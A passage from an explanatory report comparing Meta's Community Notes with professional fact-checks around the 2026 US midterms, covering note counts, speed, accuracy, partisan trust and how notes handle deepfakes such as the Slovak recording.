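The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote under the new system. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 public notes from the month before the vote and classed 1,669 as political, or about 54 a day across three of the country's largest social networks. Some notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had barred its professional fact-checkers from flagging. But many added opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

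Meta publishes only a daily selection of notes, so Mantzarlis had to collect them from a data feed behind the company's website. It also means nobody outside Meta can repeat the CCDH count for Facebook to find out how many accurate notes stayed hidden.

### Notes compared with professional fact-checks

Notes often appear sooner than professional fact-checks. In the 2022 midterms, the median fact-check came out four days after a false story first appeared, according to research cited by Laprevotte. Journalists can be much faster when a fake is important enough. Denník N called the Slovak recording a hoax within hours, and Facebook labelled it the same day, much sooner than the average note appears on X.

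Published notes are usually accurate, at least on subjects with clear evidence. Miller and colleagues cite a study that rated 97 per cent of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines as entirely accurate. Contributors often cite professional fact-checks, particularly on well-known false claims, so Meta's decision to drop its American fact-checkers may leave them with less to cite.

Notes have more legitimacy than fact-checks among people who distrust journalists. About 70 per cent of Republicans in a survey cited by Wojcik and colleagues thought that fact-checkers favoured one side. A note that both Republicans and Democrats approved is harder to dismiss. But notes did worst on partisan falsehoods, which a fact-checker can correct without the agreement of the people who believe them.

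Notes restrict speech less than any of the laws against deepfakes described above. The post stays up, its author faces no penalty and can reply, and a mistaken note does far less damage than a mistaken deletion. Meta used to show posts less often if its fact-checkers rated them false, but it doesn't do this to posts with notes. Readers can also see a note and judge it, whereas the re-ranking of hostile posts is invisible to them.

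A good note explains what is false, like the fact-checks that undid most of the harm in Dan's experiment. No published study appears to have tested whether notes protect a candidate's support in the same way. Notes should work better on a fake that is easy to disprove, like the Irish bulletin, than on one that is harder to disprove, like the Slovak recording.
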